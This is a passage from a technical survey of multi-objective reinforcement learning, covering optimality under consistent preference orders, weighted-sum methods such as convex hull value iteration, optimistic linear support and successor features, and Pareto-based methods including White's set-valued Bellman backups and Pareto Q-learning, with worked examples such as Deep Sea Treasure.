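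Their counterexample shows that a total preorder is not enough. There are two observations, $o^0$ and $o^1$, and two actions, $a^0$ and $a^1$. The process starts in $o^0$ and lasts two steps, and a fair coin determines each new observation. The preorder ranks distributions over trajectories by the expected number of times the agent takes $a^1$. A higher number is better if every trajectory in the distribution begins with $o^0, a^0, o^0$, and worse otherwise.

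At the start, no policy can guarantee that the trajectory will begin with $o^0, a^0, o^0$, because the coin may produce $o^1$. The best plan from the start is therefore never to take $a^1$. But once $o^0, a^0, o^0$ has occurred, every trajectory still possible begins that way, and the agent does better by taking $a^1$. No policy is optimal at both points. This result depends on the strict definition of optimality, since never taking $a^1$ is still optimal from the start. As with the two rooms, someone who can commit to a policy in advance may need only optimality from the start.

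The condition that rules out such reversals is weaker than independence. Colaço Carr and colleagues call a total preorder consistent if $A \succeq B$ implies

$$pA + (1-p)D \succeq pB + (1-p)D$$

for every $D$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Independence also requires the converse. A consistent ranking may turn a strict preference into a tie when both options are mixed with a third, but it may never reverse one.

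They prove that if the ranking of distributions over attainable trajectories is a total, consistent preorder, some deterministic policy is optimal. They also prove a recursive test. Let $D^\pi(h)$ be the distribution over trajectories when the agent follows $\pi$ from history $h$, and let $D^\pi(h\cdot a)$ be the distribution when it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. If

$$D^\pi(h) \succeq D^\pi(h\cdot a)$$

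for every attainable history $h$ before the end and every action $a$, then $\pi$ is optimal. When the ranking comes from expected total reward, this test becomes the Bellman optimality equation.

The proof uses backward induction on distributions instead of numbers, and it does not require continuity. At the end there is nothing to choose. At each earlier step, any other policy produces a mixture of continuations, one for each action and observation. By consistency, replacing these one at a time with the continuations under $\pi$ does not make the mixture worse. The result is a mixture of actions, each followed by $\pi$. Because the ranking is total and there are finitely many actions, one of them is best, and consistency implies that choosing it outright is at least as good as mixing.

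A ranking can be consistent without being independent, as when an agent treats any chance of disaster as an unacceptable risk. If disaster has probability zero, the agent maximises expected utility. Otherwise, it considers only the probability of disaster. It therefore strictly prefers a good outcome to a mediocre one, but is indifferent between them when each is mixed with a 1% chance of disaster. This violates independence, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem no reward function can express the ranking, yet the agent still has an optimal policy. The same is true of an agent that uses a second utility only to break ties in the first, except that its ranking violates continuity.

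Orders on distributions can have this extra freedom, but orders on the whole space of value vectors cannot, because they must also be preserved when the same reward is added to both vectors. Repeated addition turns a small improvement into a large one, so any consistent order that addition preserves also satisfies independence and comes from a cone.

The theorem has two practical limits. It covers only finitely many steps, observations and actions, so it does not apply directly to the discounted infinite-horizon problems that most algorithms here address. It also allows the policy to depend on the entire history, and no algorithm can store a separate choice for each history in a problem of realistic size. Even with two observations and two actions, a process of 20 steps has about 2.2 trillion possible trajectories.

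Colaço Carr and colleagues show that simpler policies suffice under two further assumptions. First, the agent can summarise its history by features that, together with its actions, determine both the probabilities of the next observation and the next features. Second, the ranking depends only on the weighted frequency of each feature-action pair, and is consistent when stated in terms of those frequencies. Some optimal policy then uses only the current features and the time. In a finite-horizon MOMDP, the state can serve as the feature, and the frequencies are a normalised occupancy measure, which determines the value vector. The assumptions therefore hold for every total order that comes from a cone, whether weighted-sum or lexicographic.

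## Ranking policies by a weighted sum

Linear scalarisation ranks policies by a weighted sum of their objective values, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^\pi$. The weights are non-negative and usually scaled to sum to 1, which doesn't change the ranking. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that produces several minerals. If the value vector lists the expected kilograms of each mineral and the weights are proportional to prices, the policy with the highest weighted sum also has the highest expected revenue.

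### Known weights

A weighted sum is easy to optimise because the weights pass through both the expectation and the discounted sum:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}\Bigl(\sum_{k=0}^\infty \gamma^k\,\mathbf{r}_{k+1}\Bigr) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl(\sum_{k=0}^\infty \gamma^k\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{k+1})\Bigr).$$

If all objectives share one discount factor, the right-hand side is the value of $\pi$ in an ordinary MDP whose reward at each step is $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$. Therefore, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every start state, and an agent that knows the weights can run Q-learning on this reward with the usual convergence guarantee.

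For the same reason, the agent can apply the weights to each step's reward, to each episode's total or to the average over episodes. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same policy is optimal in all three cases, whereas a non-linear utility function may favour a different policy in each.

Many implementations nevertheless learn the whole vector. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, store one estimate per objective and use the weights only to choose actions. After receiving reward $\mathbf{r}$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent finds the action $a^*$ with the largest $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*)$ and makes the correction

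$$\mathbf{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{Q}(s,a) + \alpha\bigl(\mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{Q}(s,a)\bigr).$$

Multiplying both sides by $\mathbf{w}$ gives ordinary Q-learning on the weighted reward. The update must use the same $a^*$ for every component. If it used the best action for each component separately, the estimates in the one-state example would approach $(30,30)$, which no policy attains. Roijers and colleagues explain that separate estimates can be easier to learn when the agent approximates them with a function such as a neural network, because the estimate for each objective only has to depend on the parts of the state that affect that objective.

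### Unknown weights

Sometimes the weights become known only after the agent has finished planning. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that must balance travel time against pollution, whose cost depends on the fluctuating price of pollution credits. Computing a new plan every day may take too long, so the operators can compute a set of policies in advance and pick the best one for each day's price.

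A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains an optimal policy for every weight vector. A finite convex coverage set always exists, because every weight vector has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, and there are only finitely many such policies.

If the coverage set contains policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, the best attainable value for weights $\mathbf{w}$ is

$$V^*(\mathbf{w}) = \max_{i}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi_i}.$$

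Each term is linear in $\mathbf{w}$, and the maximum of finitely many linear functions is piecewise linear and convex. With two objectives and weights $(w, 1-w)$, the graph of $V^*$ consists of straight segments whose slopes increase from left to right. In the one-state example, always taking $a_1$ has value $30w$ and always taking $a_2$ has value $30(1-w)$, so the graph is V-shaped with a minimum of 15. Always taking $a_3$ has value 10 for all weights, so it is never optimal. The first two policies therefore form a convex coverage set.

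Many papers call the solution the convex hull, meaning the set of all policies that are optimal for at least one weight vector. This set can be infinite. The policy that tosses a coin between $a_1$ and $a_2$ is optimal at equal weights, where it is worth 15, but a coverage set doesn't need it because both constant policies do equally well at those weights.

*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) illustrates the problem with guinea pigs in a maze. Each guinea pig has its own tastes and may visit one of four stashes of hay and carrot. Let $w$ be the weight on hay.

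| Location | (Hay, carrot) | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | $w$ is at least 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | $w$ is at most 0.4 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.6) | $w$ is from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 4 | (0.7, 0.4) | never |

Location 4 has more hay than location 3 and more carrot than location 1, so no other single location has more of both foods. But any animal that likes hay enough to prefer location 4 to location 3 prefers location 1 to both.

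### Convex hull value iteration

Barrett and Narayanan compute the coverage set by performing Bellman backups on sets of vectors. For each state and action, their algorithm stores a set $\mathcal{Q}(s,a)$ of the value vectors that the agent might want under some weights. The backup is

$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\Bigl(\mathbf{R}(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\operatorname{prune}\bigcup_{a'}\mathcal{Q}(s',a')\Bigr),$$

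where "prune" discards every vector that no weights select. As in any backup on sets, the sum combines the vectors from the next states in every possible way, and the algorithm prunes this result too.

To extend the guinea pig example by one step, suppose that an action pays nothing and leads with equal probability to one of two junctions, and that the discount factor is 0.8. All four locations are accessible from the first junction, but only locations 1 and 2 from the second. The backup has four steps:

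1. Pool the vectors available at each junction and prune them. The first junction keeps $(1,0)$, $(0.6,0.6)$ and $(0,1)$, and the second keeps $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.
2. Multiply every vector by the discount factor and the probability of reaching its junction, here $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$.
3. Add each vector from the first junction to each vector from the second. The six sums are $(0.8,0)$, $(0.64,0.24)$, $(0.24,0.64)$, $(0,0.8)$ and, twice, $(0.4,0.4)$.
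4. Add the immediate reward, which is zero here, and prune again. This removes $(0.4,0.4)$, because at least one other vector is worth 0.44 or more at any weights.

For every weight $w$, one of the four remaining vectors has the highest weighted sum, and the best vector changes at $w = 0.4$, $0.5$ and $0.6$. The discarded vector comes from seeking only hay at one junction and only carrot at the other. No animal with fixed weights would do that, because it would require valuing the foods differently at the two junctions.

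The proof of correctness reduces the algorithm to ordinary value iteration. For any fixed $\mathbf{w}$, the maximum of $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{q}$ over the sum of two sets equals the sum of the maxima over each set. Taking this maximum on both sides of the backup therefore gives the scalar backup for reward $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$. Pruning preserves this maximum for every $\mathbf{w}$, so the algorithm solves the problem for all weights at once.

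The amount of computation depends on how many vectors remain after pruning. With $d$ objectives, adding two sets of $n$ vectors and pruning the result takes time of order $n^{2\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ in the worst case. In some problems, each of the $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic stationary policies is optimal for some choice of weights. Barrett and Narayanan expected the extra computation to be manageable for about five objectives or fewer, and noted that any known limits on the weights reduce it.

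The algorithm was tested on a grid where an agent collects two resources and carries them home. On each of two enemy squares, the agent has a 10% chance of being attacked. An attack lowers its value on a third objective by one and sends it home with nothing. Six policies were enough to include an optimal one for every choice of non-negative weights. One goes straight to the second resource and avoids both enemies, while another collects both resources and crosses both enemy squares. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) describes a version of the algorithm that handles problems with a fixed number of steps by computing a separate set of values for each time step.

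### Optimistic linear support

Alternatively, one can run an ordinary single-objective algorithm several times with different weights. A grid of weights may miss a policy that is optimal only for weights between two grid points. Roijers and colleagues wrote in their survey that guaranteeing a complete coverage set in finitely many runs would be "a nontrivial result". Optimistic linear support, which Roijers and others developed soon afterwards, provides this guarantee. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy*, give it in the following form.

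Let $S$ be the set of value vectors found so far, and let $V_S(\mathbf{w})$ be the largest weighted sum in $S$. The function $V_S$ is piecewise linear, and the algorithm needs to test only the extreme weights and the corner weights, where the linear pieces meet. With two objectives, the gap $V^* - V_S$ on each segment is a convex function minus a linear one, so it is convex and is largest at an end of the segment. If the gap is zero at every corner and at the extreme weights, it is therefore zero everywhere. Alegre and colleagues take the general theorem from Cheng (1988).

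The algorithm keeps a queue of weights to try, and it gives priority to those with the most room for improvement. To estimate this room at $\mathbf{w}$, it solves a small linear program for the largest $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ over all vectors $\mathbf{v}$ that do not exceed the optimal values already found at other weights. This is an optimistic bound, since the process may have no policy with such a value. In the original guinea pig maze, the algorithm runs as follows:

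1. It solves the problem for the extreme weights $w=1$ and $w=0$ and finds $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.
2. These are equally good at $w=0.5$, where both are worth 0.5. The known optimal values only rule out vectors with a component above 1, so the optimistic bound is 1 and the possible improvement is 0.5.
3. Solving at $w=0.5$ finds $(0.6,0.6)$, worth 0.6. The new corner weights are 0.4 and 0.6.
4. At $w=0.6$, the best known value is 0.6. The solution at equal weights showed that the two components of any attainable vector add up to at most 1.2, so the most optimistic vector is $(1,0.2)$, worth 0.68. The possible improvement is 0.08, and by symmetry it is the same at $w=0.4$.
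5. Solving at 0.6 and at 0.4 finds nothing better than 0.6. The queue is empty, so the set is complete.

The algorithm ran the single-objective solver five times, once for each of the three vectors and once for each of the two remaining corners. In general, the number of runs is at most proportional to the number of vectors in the coverage set plus the number of corner weights. The user can also stop when no possible improvement exceeds some $\varepsilon$, and the set is then within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for all weights. If the solver is accurate only to within $\varepsilon$, the final set has the same guarantee.

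### A hidden objective

White and Kim (1980) had already shown how to solve the problem with existing methods by translating it into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent does not see the full state, so it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. According to Roijers and colleagues, the translation amounts to assuming that only one objective counts and that the agent doesn't know which.

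Each state of the POMDP is a pair $\langle s, i\rangle$, where $s$ is the state of the original problem and $i$ is the index of the true objective. The agent observes $s$ exactly but learns nothing about $i$, which never changes. If the agent believes that objective $i$ is the true one with probability $w_i$, its expected reward is $\sum_i w_i r_i = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$, so its belief serves as the weight vector. In the one-state example, an agent that believes the first objective is the true one with probability $w$ expects a reward of $3w$ from action $a_1$. A POMDP solver that finds the best policy for every belief therefore also finds the best policy for every weight vector.

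The equivalence is exact for a fixed number of steps. For an infinite horizon, the translation gives only an approximation, because infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable in general. The coverage set of the original problem can still be computed exactly. General POMDP methods also do unnecessary computation, because they handle observations that change the belief, and this problem has none. Convex hull value iteration avoids both drawbacks, although Roijers and colleagues note that its backup closely resembles the witness algorithm, a well-known POMDP method.

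### Successor features

Research on transfer between tasks uses the same mathematics under different names. It assumes that tasks share the same states, actions and transitions, and that each task's reward is a weighted sum of common features, $r_{\mathbf{w}} = \boldsymbol{\phi}\cdot\mathbf{w}$, so a new task is a new set of weights. The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted sums of $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ when the agent takes a given action in a given state and then follows the policy. Alegre and colleagues show that if the features serve as the reward vector of an MOMDP, the policy's successor features are exactly its vector-valued $\mathbf{Q}^\pi(s,a)$.

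This link gave multi-objective methods a useful way to combine policies. Suppose that the agent has stored $\mathbf{Q}^{\pi_i}$ for several policies and receives new weights. It could follow whichever stored policy has the highest weighted value from the start. Generalised policy improvement instead makes a fresh choice in every state, taking an action that maximises

$$\max_i\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

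The resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy and may be better than all of them. If the stored policies form a convex coverage set, the resulting policy is optimal for any weights.

Alegre and colleagues also bound the shortfall when the set is incomplete and each stored policy is optimal for its own weights. It is at most $\tfrac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}$ times the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights already solved, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of a feature vector. With $\gamma=0.9$ the factor is $20\,\phi_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only for weights very close to those already solved. In practice, the combination did much better than the bound guarantees. In a grid world where optimistic linear support had learned only three policies, generalised policy improvement recovered all the other policies in the coverage set. On a simulated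 robot arm with four objectives, the algorithm solved the task in five iterations, and the competing methods had not matched it after about three times as many iterations.

The equivalence holds only for linear utility. Mertens and colleagues explain that a non-linear function of each step's reward can easily be added as a feature, but successor features cannot in general represent a non-linear function of the accumulated return. They also point out that with one feature for each state, a weighted sum can represent any reward that depends only on the state. Researchers using successor features have tended to gain expressive power by adding features and keeping the utility linear, whereas multi-objective researchers have usually kept a few rewards and made the utility non-linear.

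### Networks that take the weights as input

Storing policies separately takes a lot of memory when there are many of them. Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an early method for weights that change over time. Their agent keeps a small library of policies. When the weights change, it starts from the most suitable policy and improves it by further learning. They found on two problems, one of them network routing, that a few policies could cover the infinitely many weight vectors well. Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli (2011) gave the weights to the function approximator as an additional input, so a single learned function covered all weights.

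Deep reinforcement learning now commonly uses this second design. During training, the program draws a random weight vector for each episode, gives it to the network along with the state, and uses the same weights to combine the objectives into the quantity the network learns to maximise. Afterwards, a user can enter any weights, and change them during an episode, without retraining. The network shares what it learns across similar weights, but unlike the exact algorithms, this design does not guarantee that the policy for each weight vector is optimal.

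Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train such agents on more reward functions than the weighted sums require. Their method builds on reward-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent explores without rewards and prepares for any reward function a user may later supply. Because a policy's occupancy measure determines its value under any reward function, the method learns to predict occupancy. It trains two networks, $\mathbf{F}$ and $\mathbf{B}$, so that the product $\mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathbf{B}(s',a')$ approximates the occupancy of $(s',a')$ after a start in $(s,a)$, where the vector $\mathbf{z}$ identifies the policy. For a reward function $R$, the method sets $\mathbf{z}$ to the average of $\mathbf{B}(s,a)R(s,a)$ over stored experience, and the agent takes the action with the largest $\mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathbf{z}$.

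The original reward-free method draws $\mathbf{z}$ at random during training, so the agent spends much of its time on irrelevant reward functions. Chen and colleagues instead draw random weights and compute $\mathbf{z}$ from the weighted rewards in a small random batch of stored experience. Different batches give different vectors for the same weights, so the agent trains on tasks close to the ones it will face. They also add a training signal based on the observed rewards.

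They compared the method with ten others on six simulated robots with two to five objectives, allowing each method three million steps. It had the highest average weighted return on five of the robots and came a close second on the other, a two-legged walker, with 1,870 against 1,920. On a four-legged robot with three objectives it scored 3,430, against 1,810 for the next best method and about 10 for the original reward-free method. Removing the signal from observed rewards reduced its score on the four-legged robot to −1,010, so the reward-free part does not work well alone.

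In another test, training used only the extreme weights and the equal weights. The new method's score on the four-legged robot fell slightly, to 3,110. In the detailed results, one of the two strongest competitors fell from 1,810 to 490 on this robot and stayed at 451 on a humanoid. The other improved on the four-legged robot, from 1,290 to 1,690, although Chen and colleagues write that both competitors declined notably.

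A high average return doesn't show that a user can steer the agent. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user can, using three games. They gave a trained agent 30 weight vectors and calculated, for each objective, the rank correlation between its weight and the agent's return on it. A correlation of 1 means that a higher weight always goes with a higher return.

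| Game | Correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| Tetris | combinations 0.874, dropping pieces 0.733, rotating pieces 0.695 |
| Battle arena | deaths 0.520, experience 0.737, towers 0.056 |
| Snake | food −0.160, corpses −0.655, deaths 0.959 |

In Snake, raising the weight on eating corpses tended to reduce the return from eating them. An agent that optimised exactly could not respond in this way to a change in a single weight. Suppose $\mathbf{V}$ is optimal for $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{V}'$ is optimal for $\mathbf{w}'$. Then $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V} \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}'$ and $\mathbf{w}'\cdot\mathbf{V}' \ge \mathbf{w}'\cdot\mathbf{V}$, and adding the two inequalities gives

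$$(\mathbf{w}'-\mathbf{w})\cdot(\mathbf{V}'-\mathbf{V}) \ge 0.$$

If the two weight vectors differ only in that $w'_i$ is larger than $w_i$, then $V'_i \ge V_i$. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 does not change which policies are optimal. The strong negative correlation therefore suggests that learning failed. A correlation near zero, like the one for towers, is harder to interpret because the same behaviour towards towers may be optimal for most weights.

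The problem did not show up in the usual scores. Hypervolume, a common measure of the quality of a set of solutions, was higher in the battle arena and in Snake for an agent that ignored the weights than for the agent that received them.

Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, return to a small library of basis policies, which they train together. For each weight vector, their algorithm assigns the experience to the policy that earns the highest weighted return and updates only that policy. They report an average improvement of 4.3% over the best competing method on a set of simulated robot tasks.

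They also prove that the total loss during learning depends on how much the objectives conflict. Over $T$ episodes, the loss grows in proportion to $\sqrt{(1+\Gamma)\,T}$, apart from other factors. Here $\Gamma$ measures how differently the basis policies distribute their visits to states and actions, and it ranges from 0 when the visits are identical to at most $K-1$ for $K$ policies. The proof assumes that the occupancy measure of every optimal policy is a mixture of those of the basis policies. This was only roughly true on a simulated hopping robot, where the average error was 0.443 with three basis policies and 0.231 with fifteen.

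### Policies that no weights select

The main objection to weighted sums is that they can miss policies a user would want. In the one-state example, someone who wants progress on both objectives in every step would choose $a_3$, but no weights make it optimal. Changing the weights does not produce a gradual compromise either, since the best value vector jumps from $(0,30)$ at $w=0.49$ to $(30,0)$ at $w=0.51$.

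The best-known demonstration is Deep Sea Treasure, a benchmark that Vamplew and colleagues introduced in 2011. A submarine starts in the top-left corner of a grid with ten treasures on the sea bed. It pays one unit of time per move, and the episode ends when it reaches a treasure. More valuable treasures are farther away:

| Moves | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
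| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |

Each treasure is the best available for the time it takes, so none of the ten policies is better than another on both objectives. But the eight intermediate points all lie below the straight line between the first and the last. At 14 moves, for example, the line is at a treasure value of about 90, and the actual treasure is worth 50. Van Moffaert and colleagues call a front of this shape concave. (Zhang and colleagues use the same word for a front that bulges outwards, which weighted sums handle well.)

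Without discounting, a weighted sum selects the treasure worth 124 if the weight on treasure is above about 0.13, and the treasure worth 1 if it is below. It never selects any other treasure. Van Moffaert and colleagues confirmed this by running Q-learning with weights across the whole range and measuring the hypervolume, which here is the area between the policies found and a reference point of 25 moves and no treasure. The two extreme policies alone cover $6\times124 + 18\times1 = 762$, and the weighted sum averaged exactly 762. All ten policies together would cover 1,155. A non-linear function of the objectives scored 938.29, so it found more of the front but not all of it.

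The usual reply is that a mixture policy can do better than the policies that the weighted sum misses. If the submarine goes for the farthest treasure with probability 13/18 and for the nearest one otherwise, it takes 14 moves on average and collects about 90, compared with 50 for the policy that always takes 14 moves. When the agent may randomise, mixtures of policies from a convex coverage set are enough to reach the whole Pareto front, the set of value vectors that no other vector dominates.

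The same reading applies to the statement by Chen and colleagues, citing Lu and colleagues, that weighted sums can reach every point on the front. With randomisation, every such point maximises some weighted sum, but it may tie with others. In the one-state example, $(15,15)$ ties with the rest of its edge at equal weights, so an algorithm that maximises the weighted sum may return another point on that edge instead. To get $(15,15)$, the user has to choose the mixture's probabilities, because the weights don't determine them.

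Mixtures are unacceptable when randomisation is itself objectionable, as it may be in choosing a patient's treatment, or when the result of each run matters more than the average. Mertens and colleagues observe that a patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about that one outcome, and a good average over many patients does not make up for a bad result. In the one-state example, the agent can avoid this problem by alternating between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which is worth about $(15.8, 14.2)$ in every run. The submarine cannot alternate, because each episode ends at the first treasure. If a user needs a treasure of at least 50 within 14 moves, one of the policies that the weighted sum misses always achieves this, while the mixture never does.

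## The Pareto order and sets of undominated policies

The Pareto order assumes only that more of any objective is better when the others stay the same, whereas a weighted sum also fixes exchange rates between them. The Pareto order therefore suits users whose preferences are unknown or non-linear, such as someone who needs a treasure worth at least 50 within 14 moves. Because the order leaves many pairs of policies unranked, the solution is a set of policies, and that set can be very large.

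### Dominance and the Pareto front

A vector $\mathbf{u}$ Pareto-dominates $\mathbf{v}$ if $u_i \ge v_i$ for every objective $i$ and $u_i > v_i$ for at least one. The Pareto front is the set of attainable value vectors that no other attainable vector dominates. All four locations in the guinea pig maze are on the front, including location 4, which no choice of weights selects.

Anyone whose utility function increases in every objective can ignore policies off the front. Without knowing more about the function, however, the agent can't discard anything on it. Take any vector $\mathbf{v}$ on a finite front and score each vector $\mathbf{x}$ by

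$$\min_i\,(x_i - v_i).$$

The vector $\mathbf{v}$ scores 0. Every other vector on the front has a negative score, because it must be lower than $\mathbf{v}$ on some objective or it would dominate $\mathbf{v}$. Adding a tiny multiple of $\sum_i x_i$ makes the score strictly increasing without changing which vector scores highest. Some user would therefore choose $\mathbf{v}$ over everything else. Functions of this type, called Chebyshev scalarisation functions, reappear in several algorithms below.

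When several policies share a value vector, it is enough to keep one of them. Roijers and colleagues use the term "Pareto coverage set" for a set that contains at least one policy for each vector on the front.

### Backups on sets of vectors

With one reward, a state's value is a single number because some continuation is at least as good as all the others. Under the Pareto order, several continuations may be undominated, and the best choice among them can depend on what the agent would do elsewhere. In the earlier example of two rooms, $(2,2)$ is undominated inside each room. But choosing it in both rooms is worth only $(2,2)$ from the start, whereas choosing $(10,0)$ in the left room and $(0,10)$ in the right is worth $(5,5)$. The agent can't choose between a room's two vectors by considering that room alone, so it has to pass both back to the start.

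The value of a state is therefore a set $\mathcal{V}(s)$ of vectors, and the backup is

$$\mathcal{V}(s) \leftarrow \operatorname{ND}\bigcup_a\Bigl\{\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\bigl(\mathbf{R}(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\mathbf{v}_{s'}\bigr)\ :\ \mathbf{v}_{s'}\in\mathcal{V}(s')\Bigr\},$$

where $\operatorname{ND}$ deletes every dominated vector. For each action, the agent averages every possible selection of one vector per next state, after discounting the vectors and adding the rewards. It then pools the results for all actions and deletes what is dominated, which is safe because the Pareto order comes from a convex cone.

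Convex hull value iteration performs the same steps as the Pareto backup but prunes more vectors. In the extended guinea pig example, it discards $(0.4,0.4)$, which the Pareto backup keeps because no other vector has at least 0.4 of both foods.

Suppose that an action leads with equal probability to one of two states, with no immediate reward and no discounting. The first state has the vectors $(8,0)$, $(4,4)$ and $(0,8)$, and the second has $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$. There are $3\times3=9$ selections, with averages

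$$(5,0),\ (4.5,0.5),\ (4,1),\ (3,2),\ (2.5,2.5),\ (2,3),\ (1,4),\ (0.5,4.5),\ (0,5).$$

The components of each of the nine vectors add up to 5, so none dominates another and all nine remain in the set. If no combination is dominated at each earlier stage either, and there are two next states that each have the full number of vectors, the count grows from 9 to 81, then 6,561, then about 43 million. Further actions add more candidates.

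### Policies that change over time

White's 1982 algorithm starts with the zero vector in every state and applies this backup repeatedly. In the one-state example, the first round produces $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,1)$, and keeps all three because none is dominated. The second round produces nine candidates. Taking $a_3$ twice gives $(1.9,1.9)$, which is dominated by $(3,2.7)$, the result of taking $a_1$ and then $a_2$. The other eight candidates are undominated, so the algorithm keeps them.

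The same thing happens over an infinite horizon. An agent that alternates between $a_1$ and $a_2$, starting with $a_1$, has the value

$$\Bigl(\frac{3}{1-\gamma^2},\ \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\Bigr),$$

which is about $(15.8,14.2)$ at $\gamma=0.9$. Always taking $a_3$ is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ on each objective, or $(10,10)$. Dividing the first vector by the second, component by component, gives $3/(1+\gamma)$ and $3\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. The first ratio is always above 1.5, and the second is above 1 whenever $\gamma > \tfrac12$. Alternation therefore dominates $a_3$ at any discount factor above one half. At exactly one half, it ties on the second objective and still wins on the first.

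Always taking $a_3$ is nevertheless undominated among the three deterministic stationary policies, so these policies do not suffice. White drew this conclusion for MOMDPs in general. The threshold of one half is specific to the alternating policy. Taking $a_1$ once and $a_2$ from then on is worth $(3,\ 3\gamma/(1-\gamma))$, which dominates always taking $a_3$ for every $\gamma$ from one third to two thirds. Below one third, no deterministic policy dominates always taking $a_3$, because one objective receives no reward the first time the agent takes another action, and later rewards cannot make up that loss.

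The method already given for points of the triangle produces a fixed sequence that reaches exactly $(15,15)$. The agent starts with a weight of one half on each of $a_1$ and $a_2$. At every step it takes the action with the larger weight, subtracts 0.1 from that weight and divides both weights by 0.9. If $a_1$ goes first, the sequence begins $a_1, a_2, a_2, a_1, a_2, a_1, a_1, a_2$. After these eight steps the agent has collected about $(8.55, 8.53)$, and the rest of the sequence brings the total to exactly $(15,15)$.

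Other starting weights give every other point on the edge from $(30,0)$ to $(0,30)$, so the whole edge is the Pareto front, even without randomisation. This makes the exact calculation infeasible. After $n$ rounds, every sequence of $n$ choices between $a_1$ and $a_2$ has a different value vector, and all these vectors have the highest possible sum, so none of them is dominated. White's algorithm therefore stores at least $2^n$ vectors, which is more than a million after 20 rounds.

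Another difficulty, which Mandow and colleagues point out, is that one policy can dominate another over an infinite horizon without dominating it over any finite number of steps. Suppose $\gamma=\tfrac12$. One policy receives $(1,0)$ at the first step and nothing afterwards, so it is worth $(1,0)$. Another receives $(0,1)$ at the first step and $(1,0)$ at every later step, so it is worth $(1,1)$. After any finite number of steps, the second policy still has a lower return on the first objective, so the algorithm keeps both.

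### What White's equations compute

Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension of the Bellman Equations*, disproved White's claim that his set-valued equations give exactly the undominated values of policies that choose by current state and time. The counterexample has two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, two actions, and three decisions followed by a final reward, so there are 64 such policies. A full search finds six undominated vectors from $s_1$, but the equations produce thirteen.

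One of the extra vectors is $(30.0,-7.8)$. Working backwards shows that, to achieve it, an agent in $s_1$ at the third decision must take the first action if it was in $s_1$ at the second decision and the second action if it was in $s_2$. A policy that depends only on the current state and the time can't do this.

The problem arises from choosing a separate continuation for each next state, because two continuations may later reach the same state and require different actions there. With several rewards, the agent may then have to remember which continuation it is following. This is unnecessary with one reward, since both continuations can use the best action in that state.

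Mifrani proves that the equations are correct if transitions are deterministic, or if there are at most two decisions. They are also correct in general for policies that may remember past states, a larger class than White stated. According to *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP*, an R package now includes White's procedure with Mifrani's correction.

### Pareto Q-learning

White's algorithm requires the transition probabilities and rewards as input. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, adapted it to an agent that learns from experience.

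Ordinary Q-learning moves an old estimate part of the way towards a new one. When each estimate is a set of vectors, it is unclear which old vector should move towards which new one. Labelling the vectors does not solve this, because the sets keep changing. When the agent tries a new action in the next state, a vector may appear that has no counterpart in the old set. When an estimate changes, a vector that the agent has been refining may become dominated, and the earlier updates to it are wasted.

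Pareto Q-learning avoids the matching problem by storing two things separately for each state and action: the average immediate reward $\bar{\mathbf{R}}(s,a)$ and the current set of undominated vectors at the next state, $\operatorname{ND}(s,a)$. Whenever the agent needs the full set, it computes

$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a) = \{\bar{\mathbf{R}}(s,a) + \gamma\mathbf{v} : \mathbf{v}\in \operatorname{ND}(s,a)\}.$$

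Only the average reward needs gradual correction, because the agent replaces the set of future vectors with the latest version. If transitions are random, the agent stores a separate average reward and set of future vectors for each next state, counts how often each transition occurs, and uses these frequencies to average the vectors.

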